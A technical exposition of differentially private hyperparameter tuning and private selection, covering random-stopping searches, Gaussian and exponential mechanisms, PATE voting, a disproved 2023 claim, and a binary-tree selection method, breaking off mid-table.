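Kamalika Chaudhuri and Staal Vinterbo published the first improvement on composition in 2013. They assumed that the training algorithm is stable, meaning that changing one training record changes the trained model's validation score only a little. The score then has the small sensitivity that private selection needs. Liu and Talwar object that such an assumption can be hard to enforce.

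In 2016, researchers who trained image classifiers with DP-SGD estimated the cost of tuning from a theorem that Anupam Gupta and colleagues had proved in 2010. Each run picks a setting at random. The theorem assumes that a run reaches some target number of correct validation labels with probability at least p. It then guarantees, with probability 1 − β, a model that falls short of the target by at most

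(4/ε′)·ln(1/(ε′βp)) records,

at a privacy cost of 8ε′ for the validation records. With ε′ = 0.5, β = 0.05 and 10,000 validation records, the shortfall stays below 100 records, or one percentage point, as long as p is at least 1/6,700. By this estimate, a developer could try 6,700 settings at ε = 4.

The estimate does not include computing time. The procedure in the theorem requires (1/(ε′βp))²·ln(1/(ε′βp)) training runs, which is about 900 billion for 6,700 settings and still about 130 million for 100 settings.

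### How a random number of runs hides the failures

Liu and Talwar removed the factor m by making the number of runs random. Each run uses a setting drawn at random, and after each run the search ends with probability γ. When it ends, the developer releases the best result but keeps the number of runs secret. That number follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ. If each run satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, the whole search satisfies pure 3ε-differential privacy, however small γ is.

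In the example with good and poor runs, the search may now end after one or two runs, so a poor result no longer requires ten poor runs in a row. With ten expected runs (γ = 0.1), the probability of a poor result is 21 percent on D and 3.5 percent on D′. The ratio is about 6, compared with 22,000 for exactly ten runs.

The proof is short. For a possible result y, let p be the probability that a single run gives y, p₀ the probability that it gives something better, and p₁ = p₀ + p. After j runs, y is the best result with probability (1 − p₀)^j − (1 − p₁)^j. Multiplying this by γ(1 − γ)^(j−1), the probability that the search ends after exactly j runs, and summing over j gives

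γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀)·(γ + (1 − γ)p₁)].

Changing one patient's data changes p, p₀ and p₁ each by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and the two brackets therefore each change by at most that factor, and the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). With a fixed number of runs there is no sum, and a change in 1 − p₀ is raised to the power j.

The privacy loss falls to 2ε if the developer knows in advance what score is good enough, repeats the training until a run reaches that threshold, and releases that run's model. The probability of releasing a particular model is its probability in a single run divided by the probability that a run reaches the threshold, and each of these changes by a factor of at most e^ε. If the threshold is too high, the search may never end. The developer could lower it step by step, but Liu and Talwar show that going through R thresholds in this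 way can multiply the privacy loss by R.

They also found a method that needs no threshold and has a privacy loss of only slightly more than 2ε, plus a small δ. But their bound on its number of runs includes a factor of more than 10¹⁸ if it is to come within 0.1 of the best median score with a failure probability of 0.1. They proved that any method that reliably finds good settings must have a privacy loss of at least roughly 2ε.

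Random stopping also needs many runs, because the search can end before it tries a good setting. Suppose only one of m settings is good, and the search should try it with probability 1 − β. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) shows that the expected number of runs must then be (m − 1)(1/β − 1). For 100 settings and a probability of 95 percent, that is 1,881 runs, whereas trying every setting once takes 100. The paper's own learning problem has only about log n settings. Trying them one by one gave an error bound that depends on the number of settings in the same way as with random stopping, but took about log n runs instead of n² log n.

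These figures assume the worst case. Neighbouring learning rates often work almost equally well. If ten of the 100 settings are good, an expected 171 runs are enough.

### The logarithmic distribution and the Rényi theorem

Papernot and Steinke asked which distributions of the number of runs K give good privacy. Let x be the probability that a single run gives nothing better than a certain result, and let f(x) = E[x^K]. The probability of releasing a result y is its probability in a single run times an average slope of f. The slope determines the privacy loss. For exactly k runs the slope is k·x^(k−1), so if x changes by some factor, the slope changes by that factor to the power k − 1.

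They instead used a family of distributions, the truncated negative binomial, whose slope is proportional to

(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − x))^(−(1+η)).

Here 1 − x is the probability that a run gives a better result. This probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the slope changes by a factor of at most e^((1+η)ε). The change in p adds at most another ε to the privacy loss, so the whole procedure is (2 + η)ε-differentially private. Setting η = 1 gives the geometric distribution and Liu and Talwar's 3ε. Setting η = 0 gives the logarithmic distribution, in which the probability of k runs is proportional to (1 − γ)^k/k, and reduces the bound to 2ε.

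Negative values of η bring the privacy loss below 2ε but make the search poor. At η = −1/2, the search ends after a single run at least half the time, however large the expected number of runs. The logarithmic distribution has the same weakness to a lesser degree. For a 50 percent chance of trying the one good setting among 100, it needs 1,066 expected runs, while the geometric distribution needs 99. For a 95 percent chance, the logarithmic distribution needs about 10³⁸ expected runs.

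DP-SGD does not satisfy pure differential privacy, so Papernot and Steinke also proved a Rényi version. Suppose a single run has Rényi parameter ε(λ) at order λ, and ε̂ at another order λ̂, which the developer may choose freely. The whole search then has, at order λ, a parameter of at most

ε(λ) + (1 + η)(1 − 1/λ̂)·ε̂ + (1 + η)·ln(1/γ)/λ̂ + ln E[K]/(λ − 1).

The leading term is the privacy loss of one run. The two terms with λ̂ replace the (1 + η)ε of the pure case, and the last term grows only with the logarithm of the expected number of runs.

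In this example, each training run satisfies 0.1-zCDP and the number of runs follows a logarithmic distribution with mean ten, for which γ is about 0.027. At λ = 12.6 and λ̂ = 6.0, the four terms are 1.26, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, which total 2.56. Converting to (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.89, so ε is 3.45. This conversion is somewhat tighter than the standard formula for zCDP. The table compares this search with others over the same ten settings.

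| Search over ten settings | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Probability of trying a given setting |
|---|---|---|
| One run with a random setting | 2.14 | 10% |
| Logarithmic, ten expected runs | 3.45 | 42% |
| Geometric, ten expected runs | 4.07 | 53% |
| Every setting exactly once | 7.77 | 100% |

Trying every setting once is more competitive than it appears in the table, because the developer can add more noise to each run. With about twice the noise, all ten runs together also have a privacy loss of 3.45. The developer must then choose between a 42 percent chance of trying the best setting and the certainty of trying it with about twice the noise.

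Random stopping compares better when there are more settings. With 100 expected runs over 100 settings, the logarithmic search has a privacy loss of only 4.05. For the same privacy loss, trying every setting once would need 5.6 times the noise in each run. But the logarithmic search has only a 31 percent chance of trying any given setting.

Papernot and Steinke also analysed drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution, which rarely gives a number far below its mean. With a mean of about 300 runs, the search has a 95 percent chance of trying the one good setting among 100. The privacy loss grows with the logarithm of the mean. If the number drawn is zero, the search returns an arbitrary output that does not depend on the data. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they tuned the learning rate of a small neural network between 0.025 and 1 and averaged the results over 500 repetitions.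 The Poisson search gave the best accuracy for its privacy loss.

If each run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁶, a Poisson search with 300 expected runs can raise δ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. That is larger than 1/n for a file of 10,000 patients, which is 10⁻⁴, so the developer would have to use a much smaller δ for each run.

### Improvements since 2023

In 2023, Edith Cohen and colleagues found a rule that spreads the runs more evenly over the settings. As Zadicario and Milo describe it, the developer draws a secret number p between 0 and 1, with Pr[p ≤ x] = x^c for some c > 0. For each setting, the developer plans τ runs and carries out each with probability p. Releasing the best result uses (2 + c)ε of the privacy budget. With c = 1 and τ = 20, the search uses 3ε and misses a given setting with probability 1/21 (4.8 percent). For 100 settings, it takes 1,000 expected runs, compared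 with 1,881 for the geometric search.

The accounting also improved. Converting Rényi differential privacy to ε and δ loses some accuracy. For a single Gaussian query with 0.1-zCDP, the conversion gives ε = 2.14 at δ = 10⁻⁶, but the exact value is 1.99. In 2024, Antti Koskela, Rachel Redberg and Yu-Xiang Wang avoided this conversion by working with the privacy profile, the smallest δ that an algorithm satisfies at each ε. They bounded the profile of a whole search from the profile of a single run, and their numerical bounds were tighter than the Rényi ones.

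Liu and Talwar's theorem and the Rényi theorem both need one privacy bound that holds for every setting. So they do not help a developer who wants to tune the privacy level itself, for example to find the smallest ε at which a model reaches 90 percent accuracy. The obvious approach is to start with a small ε and double it until the model is good enough. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, note that this can use four times the ideal ε. One factor of two comes from adding up the ε values of all the attempts, and the other from overshooting the right level.

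This search gives each setting i its own ε_i, and the privacy loss is only about 2ε_i if it selects setting i. If it compares models trained at ε = 0.5 and ε = 4 and selects the first, the privacy loss is about 1. This is an ex-post guarantee, meaning the privacy loss depends on the output.

A version of the sparse vector technique for counts shows why the losing candidates can add nothing to the privacy loss. It adds noise to the threshold and to each count, and stops at the first count that passes. Suppose one patient's data changes, and each count moves by at most one. Raising the noisy threshold by one keeps every earlier count below it, so their noise need not change. Only the winner's noise has to rise, by at most two, to keep it the same distance above the threshold. The total privacy loss is 2ε_i for the winner plus a small ε′ for the threshold.

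A developer who must promise a single ε in advance can promise only the largest possible privacy loss. But a developer can also keep a running total of the actual losses and stop when a fixed privacy budget runs out. Ghazi and colleagues report that their search did better on linear regression than two earlier ex-post methods, which work only with Laplace or Gaussian noise.

In *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing*, Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2026) study a search that tries settings in order and stops at the first one whose runs succeed often enough, for example by reaching 90 percent accuracy at least half the time. Their method runs each setting a random number of times and guarantees pure ε-differential privacy, even when individual runs have a positive δ. The developer can change the required success rate during the search.

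The weakness of this approach is that it may either accept or reject a setting across a wide range of success rates. Suppose each run uses a tenth of the total ε, the search has reached its hundredth setting, and the failure probability is 0.05. The method should accept a setting that succeeds half the time, but it guarantees rejection only when the success rate is lower than that by some factor. By the formulas of Chaturvedi and colleagues, this factor is about 330,000 for Liu and Talwar's earlier method and about 360 for the new one, ignoring a constant of at most 2. The new method might therefore still accept a setting that succeeds once in 500 runs.

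If each run uses only a hundredth of the total ε, the factor falls below 2, but such runs have to be very noisy. Chaturvedi and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this kind of gap entirely. At a total ε of 1, their lower bound on the factor in the example is only about 2, far below 360.

### When earlier results guide the search

The random-stopping theorems assume that each run draws its setting independently of earlier results. Bayesian optimisation breaks this assumption because it fits a model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next setting, either from the whole range or from near the current best. Papernot and Steinke warn that such adaptive searches need their own analysis. Composition covers them if every score the search uses is private, but the total privacy loss then grows with the number of runs.

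Composition can be practical when the grid is small. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) tunes the learning rate of its baseline models this way. It states its guarantees in Gaussian differential privacy, where the parameter μ means that telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling apart two Gaussian distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. Choosing the learning rate uses half of the total μ, and a final training run on the combined training and validation records uses the rest.

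Because the squares of μ add up, using half of μ for tuning takes a quarter of the squared budget. The final run keeps √0.75, or 87 percent, of the total μ, so it needs about 15 percent more noise than it would without tuning. To bound sensitivity, the method caps each record's validation loss at 5.0. It chooses only the learning rate privately and takes the other settings from the combined results of a separate hyperparameter search.

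### Checkpoints from a single DP-SGD run

Choosing among 100 checkpoints from one DP-SGD run is much easier than choosing among 100 separate runs, because the usual privacy guarantee for the run already covers every checkpoint and only the choice among them adds privacy loss. Some other analyses prove a smaller ε, but only for the final parameters, so a developer who wants to choose an earlier checkpoint cannot use them.

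The random-stopping theorems do not apply directly to these checkpoints because they assume independent runs. Checkpoint 41 continues from checkpoint 40, so if one is poor, the other probably is too. The developer does not need the theorems here, because the run's privacy guarantee would allow the developer to publish every checkpoint. The analysis can therefore treat the checkpoints as fixed, and the exponential mechanism works again. One patient then changes each checkpoint's number of correct labels by at most one, even if that patient's record was used in training. The privacy loss from training already covers the record's effect on the checkpoints.

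Suppose the run satisfies 0.5-zCDP and the developer scores the checkpoints on the training records. Selecting one with the exponential mechanism at ε = 1 adds 0.125, for a total of 0.625-zCDP. By the standard formula, ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ rises from 5.8 to 6.5. The same argument is valid for 100 separate runs, but the total must then include the privacy loss from training all 100 models, which is 50-zCDP if each run satisfies 0.5-zCDP.

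The random-stopping theorems apply to repetitions of any private procedure, so developers can try several settings and also choose the best checkpoint within each run. Each repetition can consist of a DP-SGD run, a private choice among its checkpoints and a noisy score for the chosen checkpoint. If these three steps together satisfy 0.1-zCDP, a logarithmic search with ten expected repetitions has a total privacy loss of 3.45, as before.

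### Scoring on the training records or on other people's

Scoring the checkpoints of a single run on other people's records reduces the privacy loss. In the example above, the loss is then 0.5-zCDP for training patients and 0.125-zCDP for validation patients. Under the add-or-remove convention these losses are not summed, so the whole procedure satisfies 0.5-zCDP instead of 0.625-zCDP. Separate records also give a fairer estimate of performance, since a checkpoint that overfits its training records can score well on them and badly on new patients. However, records that the developer sets aside for validation cannot improve the training.

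A search over repeated runs needs a private score for each run to compare them. Liu and Talwar add Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε₂) to the accuracy on n validation records. If training satisfies ε₁-differential privacy, one run with its score is ε₁-differentially private for the training patients and ε₂-differentially private for the validation patients. Drawing the number of runs from a geometric distribution triples both parameters. With ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.5, the search has a parameter of 3 for training patients and 1.5 for validation patients. If the developer scores the models on the training records instead, the parameter is 1.5 for each run and 4.5 for the search.

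The noise does little harm when there are many validation records. At ε₂ = 0.5, its scale is two records. Even among 2,000 runs, the largest noise value is typically about 15 records, or 0.15 percentage points when n = 10,000.

The developer can avoid tripling the validation patients' privacy loss by publishing only the winning model and not its score. Adding Gumbel noise of scale 2/(nε₂) to each accuracy, instead of Laplace noise, makes the choice among the finished models an exponential mechanism. The validation patients' loss is then ε₂ however many runs there were, because neither the models nor the number of runs depends on their records. The training patients' loss is still 3ε₁, because for them adding noise to a score is post-processing. In the example, the validation patients' loss falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

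## Gaussian noise on every score, 2018 to 2026

A developer who trains with DP-SGD already adds Gaussian noise at every step and runs software that totals the privacy loss. Choosing the checkpoint with the same tools would be convenient. *Complexity of Differentially Private Selection via Federated APIs* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that many private systems are built around one operation. It limits each person's contribution to a sum, adds Gaussian noise, and passes the privacy loss to a Rényi accountant, which adds it to the running total.

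Gaussian noise also has thin tails, so very large errors are rare. If one candidate leads another by four standard deviations of the noise, Gaussian noise reverses their order with probability 0.23 percent, compared with 0.67 percent for Laplace noise of the same standard deviation. At a lead of eight standard deviations, the probabilities are 8 in a billion for Gaussian noise and 41 in a million for Laplace noise.

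### The noisy vote in PATE

An early use of this kind of selection in machine learning was choosing labels. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) splits the private records into disjoint parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the class of a public, unlabelled input, and the system reveals only the class with the highest noisy vote count. A "student" model learns from these labels, and the developer releases only the student. The first version of PATE used Laplace noise. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with Gaussian noise.

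Each person's data is used to train only one teacher. If that teacher changes its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the vote counts change by a Euclidean distance of Δ = √2. The Gaussian mechanism's Rényi privacy loss, λΔ²/(2σ²), is therefore λ/σ² per round of voting, whether there are 10 classes or 150. Revealing only the winner is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

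The privacy loss is smaller still when the teachers agree. If the top class leads another by g votes, the noise puts the other class ahead with probability ½·erfc(g/(2σ)), where erfc is the complementary error function. Adding these probabilities over all the other classes bounds the chance q of revealing a different label. Papernot and colleagues proved a bound on the Rényi privacy loss that goes to zero as q does. To illustrate the advantage over Laplace noise, they put q at about 10⁻⁷ for a lead of 4σ, but their formula gives the 0.23 percent above for each other class. The bound also depends on the private votes, so publishing the total privacy loss would leak information. They therefore add noise to that total, which raises it by less than half.

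Their test used 150 kinds of printed character and 5,000 teachers. With Laplace noise, the student reached 72.4 percent accuracy at ε = 4.3. With Gaussian noise and a rule that skips inputs on which the teachers disagree or the student already does well, it reached 73.2 percent at ε = 0.84. A model trained without privacy reached 82.2 percent. The skipping rule accounts for part of the reduction in ε, so the test does not show how much of it came from the change in noise.

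*PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026) uses the Gaussian vote to generate synthetic tables because the accounting for the Laplace version became numerically unstable when the vote was close.

### Why releasing every noisy score costs √m

One patient can change all m validation scores at once, so they lack the property that lets PATE add little noise. The list of scores can move by a Euclidean distance of as much as √m·Δ, and the noise on every score must grow in proportion to that distance.

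*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) gives a standard rule that sets the noise for a single result at σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε when ε and δ are below 1. At the boundary of ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 5.3Δ, or 53 records for a list of 100 counts. An exact formula in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that 4.2Δ is enough, or 42 records for the same list. For a million candidates, the exact formula requires noise of about 4,200 records in a file of 10,000.

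In *Nearly-Optimal Private Selection via Gaussian Mechanism*, Leeman and Manurangsi (2025) call this the trivial baseline and improve on it by choosing Gaussian queries one after another. The baseline matters because developers get it when they treat the winner as post-processing of the noisy scores, as PATE does.

Adding Gaussian noise to every score can hide all the discoveries in a large study. Kuang, Gang and Xia (2026), in *Gaussian Differentially Private e-values*, tested 6,196,160 genetic variants for a link with lupus. They gave each variant an e-value, which measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the variant has no link. For a single variant to count as a discovery at the 5 percent level, the logarithm of its e-value must reach about 19. One person's data could change each logarithm by at most 0.005, but protecting all six million together required noise with a standard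 deviation of 50. The method also had to lower each logarithm by about 1,240 to keep the e-values valid, and it produced no discoveries. Methods that first chose up to a few hundred promising variants privately, and added noise only to those, recovered a large share of the discoveries made without privacy.

### Revealing only the winner

The √m rule adds enough noise to protect privacy even if the developer publishes every noisy score. Much less noise is enough if the developer keeps the scores secret and names only the winner. The derivation below starts by fixing the noise of all options but one and treating the best of the others as a threshold. This step is familiar from online learning, where *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026), for example, uses it.

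Fix the noise of every candidate except i, and let T be the highest noisy score among the others. On dataset D, candidate i wins if its own noise exceeds t = T − q_i(D). On a neighbouring dataset D′, T can rise by at most Δ and candidate i's score can fall by at most Δ, so the threshold t rises by at most 2Δ.

Now measure everything in standard deviations, with x = t/σ and s = 2Δ/σ, and let Q(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. Candidate i wins with probability Q(x) on D and at least Q(x + s) on D′. For large x, Q(x) is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), so

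Q(x)/Q(x + s) ≈ e^(xs + s²/2).

This ratio has no upper limit. The further candidate i is behind, the more its victory reveals. But such a victory is also very unlikely, and δ can cover it. Let x₀ be the point at which Q(x₀) = δ/m. If x is above x₀, candidate i wins on D with probability at most δ/m. If x is at most x₀, the ratio is largest at x₀, and enough noise keeps it below e^ε. In both cases

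Q(x) ≤ e^ε·Q(x + s) + δ/m.

Averaging over the other candidates' noise gives the same inequality for the overall probabilities:

Pr[M(D) = i] ≤ e^ε·Pr[M(D′) = i] + δ/m.

For any set of candidates, adding up these inequalities produces at most m terms of δ/m, which is the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

What remains is the size of the noise. Because Q(x) is at most e^(−x²/2) for x ≥ 0, x₀ is at most √(2 ln(m/δ)). Setting s times this value equal to ε gives

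σ ≈ 2Δ√(2 ln(m/δ))/ε.

For 100 checkpoints, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 12.1Δ. An exact calculation of the tails gives 11.7Δ, so the approximations add slightly more noise than necessary here. For counts under the add-or-remove convention, half the noise is enough, as with the exponential mechanism.

The error bound follows from the same kind of tail. A candidate that is r records behind can beat the best one only if the difference between their noise values exceeds r. That difference is Gaussian with standard deviation √2·σ, so this happens with probability at most e^(−r²/(4σ²)). Over all m candidates, the loss is therefore at most 2σ√(ln(m/β)) with probability 1 − β. Substituting for σ gives

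(4√2·Δ/ε)·√(ln(m/δ)·ln(m/β)).

When δ is around 1/m and β is fixed, both logarithms are of order log m, and so is the error. With a much smaller δ, ln(1/δ) dominates the first logarithm.

The table gives the noise and the error bounds in records, for scores with sensitivity 1, at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05. The last column is the bound for the exponential mechanism, which needs no δ.

| Candidates | σ if all noisy scores are public | σ if only the winner is | Loss bound, winner only | Loss bound, exponential mechanism |
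|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 11 | 52 | 11 |
| 100 | 42 | 12 | 67 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 422 | 14 | 95 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,225 | 15 | 122 | 34 |

With eight or more candidates, keeping the scores secret needs less noise than releasing them, and the saving soon becomes very large as the number of candidates grows. But with 100 candidates, the exponential mechanism's error bound is still about a quarter of the bound for Gaussian noise, and its privacy guarantee is stronger. The Gaussian's thin tails reduce the error for a given σ, but they are also why σ must grow with m.

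The accounting is also less convenient than it first seemed, because the derivation gives an ε and a δ rather than a Rényi DP bound that a developer can add to the one for DP-SGD. In the earlier example, where training alone had ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, adding a selection step that uses Gaussian noise with ε = 1 brings the total ε to 6.8 and doubles δ. With the exponential mechanism, the total was 6.5 at the original δ. The developer could instead use the Rényi DP bound for releasing the full list of noisy scores, but that reintroduces the factor of √m.

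### Why Gaussian noise needs a δ

The ratio in the derivation grows because the hazard rate of Gaussian noise, which is its density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x, grows roughly in proportion to x. For Laplace noise the hazard rate is constant beyond zero, so shifting a high threshold by a given amount always changes the probability of exceeding it by the same factor.

The unbounded hazard rate of Gaussian noise also causes difficulty in other fields. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) picks the winner of a forecasting contest by adding noise to the scores, so that forecasters have little to gain by misreporting. Its proof works for Laplace noise but not for Gaussian noise, under which a forecaster's incentive to gamble would keep growing the further behind they were. Gaussian noise can still work well despite its hazard rate. *Beyond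 the Hazard Rate* (Li and Tewari, 2017) showed that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors in multi-armed bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks among options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. This disproved a conjecture that Gaussian noise must perform badly in these problems. In private selection, the growing hazard rate makes δ positive unless something limits how far behind a candidate can be.

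### Pure privacy when the scores have a bounded range

Accuracy has such a limit because it always lies between 0 and 1. *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise* (Lebensold, Precup and Balle, 2024) uses limits of this kind to prove a pure differential privacy guarantee for Gaussian report noisy max. Suppose every score lies between a and b, and let c = b − a.

The worst case is a victory for a hopeless candidate. On D′, m − 1 candidates have the top score b and the last has the bottom score a. On D, the m − 1 leaders are at b − Δ and the last is at a + Δ, so it is 2Δ closer to them. The most revealing output is the last candidate's name. Lebensold and colleagues proved that this is the worst pair by showing that the ratio of the two probabilities never falls when the gap to any leader widens. The largest possible gaps therefore give the largest ratio, which is

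R = E[Φ(z − (c − 2Δ)/σ)^(m−1)] / E[Φ(z − c/σ)^(m−1)],

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable is at most x. The numerator is the last candidate's chance of winning on D, and the denominator is its chance on D′.

The theorem as printed sets ε equal to R, but this must be a slip for ln R, because the proof bounds a ratio of probabilities, which differential privacy limits to e^ε. Also, if Δ = 0, the records have no effect on the scores and ε should be 0, but R is 1. The paper's formula for the noisy threshold test needs the same correction.

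When the range is much wider than the noise, ln R is roughly 2Δc/σ². For 100 checkpoints and 10,000 patients, c is 10,000 records, and a pure guarantee with ε = 1 needs noise of about 140 records. That is more than three times the 42 records needed to publish every noisy score with δ = 10⁻⁶. As ε shrinks, the σ required for the pure guarantee grows as 1/√ε, while the σ required under the √m rule grows nearly as fast as 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 the pure guarantee needs slightly less noise, about 660 records against 690, but both amounts are too large for choosing among similar checkpoints.

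A developer can shrink c by clipping the scores to a range chosen in advance. For example, treating any accuracy below 90 percent as 90 and any above 92 as 92 reduces c to 200 records and the noise to about 22. Differences outside that range no longer affect the choice, so the developer must have a good idea of the scores beforehand.

Lebensold and colleagues found that their bound helps most in the "high privacy, low data regime". They took the electricity use of 300 customers over 364 days and looked for the day when it was highest. They measured accuracy as one minus the average shortfall from the true peak, as a share of the maximum. The pure bound reached 90 percent accuracy at less than half the ε that the √m accounting needed with δ = 0.003. With bicycle-sharing data, the advantage shrank when they cut the number of days from 365 to 90.

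The √m rule is an easy baseline to beat. On the electricity data at ε = 1, with scores scaled to between 0 and 1, the √m rule requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the pure bound requires about 0.09. The tail derivation above requires only 0.03 at the same δ. The exponential mechanism's Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 0.009 and requires no δ. Lebensold and colleagues describe the exponential mechanism and permute-and-flip as competitive. They suggest that their own method may be easier to calibrate because each noisy score can be computed separately, but scores with Gumbel noise can also be computed separately.

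### A 2023 claim that the noise need not grow with m

In 2023, Xia and Cai published a private method for testing many hypotheses that repeatedly uses Gaussian noise to pick the most promising hypothesis. They claimed that noise with variance 8Δ²/μ² on each score makes each pick (μ/√2)-Gaussian differentially private, however many hypotheses there are. This would improve on the derivation above, in which σ grows with √(ln m), but Kuang and colleagues showed that the claim is false. A 2025 method had also relied on it.

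The counterexample has 2N candidates in two groups of N. On dataset D, every candidate in the second group scores higher than every candidate in the first by a small gap γ. On the neighbouring dataset D′, the first group scores higher by the same gap. An attacker sees only which candidate won, and guesses D if the winner is in the second group and D′ if it is in the first.

With two candidates, the noise often hides the gap. When each group has N candidates, its highest noisy score is the maximum of N similar Gaussian values, and the spread of that maximum shrinks roughly as σ/√(2 ln N). The gap γ stays the same, so for large enough N the highest noisy score overall almost always comes from the group with the higher scores, and the attacker is almost always right.

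Kuang and colleagues calculated the effect for 2,000,000 candidates, with Δ = 1, γ = 0.49 and a claimed μ of 0.71 for one pick. In this example, an attacker whose two kinds of error are equally likely is wrong about 30 percent of the time, when the claim implies at least 36 percent. The breach is modest even with two million candidates because √(ln N) grows slowly, but it disproves the guarantee.

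The mistake in the original proof lies in how it treats δ. Xia and Cai showed that for each single candidate i,

Pr[M(D) = i] ≤ e^ε·Pr[M(D′) = i] + δ.

Differential privacy requires this for every set of candidates. Adding up the inequalities for a set of k candidates leaves an error term of kδ, which is Nδ for the set used in the attacker's test. The earlier derivation avoids this by allowing each candidate only δ/m, which is why m appears inside its logarithm.

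The counterexample also shows that σ must grow with N. The odds that the higher-scoring group wins are about e^(γ√(2 ln N)/σ) to 1. If δ is negligible, privacy requires these odds to be at most e^ε, so σ must be at least about γ√(2 ln N)/ε. For general scores γ can be as large as Δ, so the derivation's σ has the right order in m, apart from a constant factor and the dependence on δ.

None of this affects PATE's vote, because one person can change only two counts there, whereas one person changes all 2N scores in the counterexample. One patient can likewise change the score of every checkpoint in a set.

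Kuang and colleagues used Gumbel noise instead of Gaussian noise to select the winner, but kept Gaussian noise for publishing its e-value. The maximum of N Gumbel variables with scale b is also a Gumbel variable with scale b, shifted up by b·ln N. The shift is the same for both groups and cancels, so the attacker is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(γ/b)) for any number of candidates N. With the scale Kuang and colleagues use for the same target, that probability is 47 percent.

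## Selection built from Gaussian queries alone, 2019 to 2026

A developer can add Gaussian noise to every score at once, or make queries one at a time and use each noisy answer to choose the next query. Each query can compute any number from the records, not just one checkpoint's score, as long as one patient can change that number by at most 1. Thomas Steinke asked in 2019 whether such queries can choose a candidate as accurately as the exponential mechanism does, and he reposted the question in May 2025 because it was still open (Steinke 2025, *Open Problem*).

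### The open problem

In Steinke's formal version, the algorithm accesses the records only through k queries of sensitivity 1, and each answer has fresh Gaussian noise of variance k. One answer satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/(2k), so all k answers together satisfy 1/2-zCDP for any k, but more queries make every answer noisier. The algorithm must then choose among candidates that each have a loss of sensitivity 1, such as the number of records a checkpoint labels wrongly. The expected loss of the chosen candidate must exceed the lowest loss by at most a constant times log m.

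The exponential mechanism meets this target, and Steinke and Ullman's lower bound rules out a much smaller error. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) generalizes that bound to choosing the s most common of m items, where the error grows as √s·log m. Querying each of the m losses separately gives a much larger error than the target, because k is then m and the noise has a standard deviation of √m.

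The reverse task, answering a numerical query q with the exponential mechanism, is easy. The candidates are the possible answers y, and the loss of each is |q(D) − y|. If noisy queries could also replace the exponential mechanism, the two basic tools of differential privacy would be interchangeable. Steinke concedes that the exponential mechanism works fine in practice, but the hope was that a different algorithm might suggest new ways to outperform it, as some methods already do when one candidate is far better than the rest.

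### A binary tree over eight checkpoints

Steinke's partial solution arranges the candidates as the leaves of a binary tree and walks down from the root. At each fork, the algorithm asks for

q(D) = ½·(lowest loss in the left half − lowest loss in the right half).

If the noisy answer is positive, the right half seems to contain the better candidate, and the walk continues there. Otherwise it continues in the left half. One patient can change each of the two lowest losses by at most 1, possibly in opposite directions, so their difference can change by up to 2 and half the difference by up to 1.

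Suppose checkpoints 1 to 8 mislabel 912, 905, 930, 921, 900, 908, 903 and 940 of the validation records. Checkpoint 5 is the best. Reaching one of eight leaves takes three queries, so k = 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 records. The table shows the path to checkpoint 5.

| Checkpoints compared | Lowest losses | Exact query value | Chance of a wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
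| 1–4 and 5–8 | 905 and 900 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 5–6 and 7–8 | 900 and 903 | −1.5 | 19% |
| 5 and 6 | 900 and 908 | −4 | 1% |

All three turns are right with probability 74 percent. A wrong turn often adds few errors. At the second fork, it usually leads to checkpoint 7, which mislabels only three more records. On average, the chosen checkpoint mislabels 0.98 more records than the best one. For the same ρ, the exponential mechanism chooses checkpoint 5 with probability 95 percent and mislabels an average of 0.18 more records than the best.

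### The tree's error bound

The proof follows the lowest loss that is still reachable as the walk goes down. A right turn leaves it unchanged. A wrong turn raises it by the difference between the two halves, which is 2|q|. The noise causes a wrong turn with probability Q(|q|/√k), where Q(v) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds v. The expected increase at one fork is therefore at most

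2|q|·Q(|q|/√k) ≤ 2√k · max over v ≥ 0 of v·Q(v).

If the two halves differ a lot, a wrong turn is expensive but very unlikely. If they are almost equal, it is likely but costs almost nothing. The product v·Q(v) peaks at about 0.17, when v is about 0.75. Each fork therefore adds at most 0.34·√k to the expected loss, and the k forks together add at most

0.34·k^1.5, with k = ⌈log₂ m⌉.

The tree and the exponential mechanism must be compared at the same level of privacy. The tree satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/2, and by the ε²/8 rule the exponential mechanism has the same ρ at ε = 2. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* bounds that mechanism's expected loss by (2/ε)·ln m, which equals ln m at ε = 2.

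| Candidates | Tree's bound, in records | Exponential mechanism's bound, in records |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
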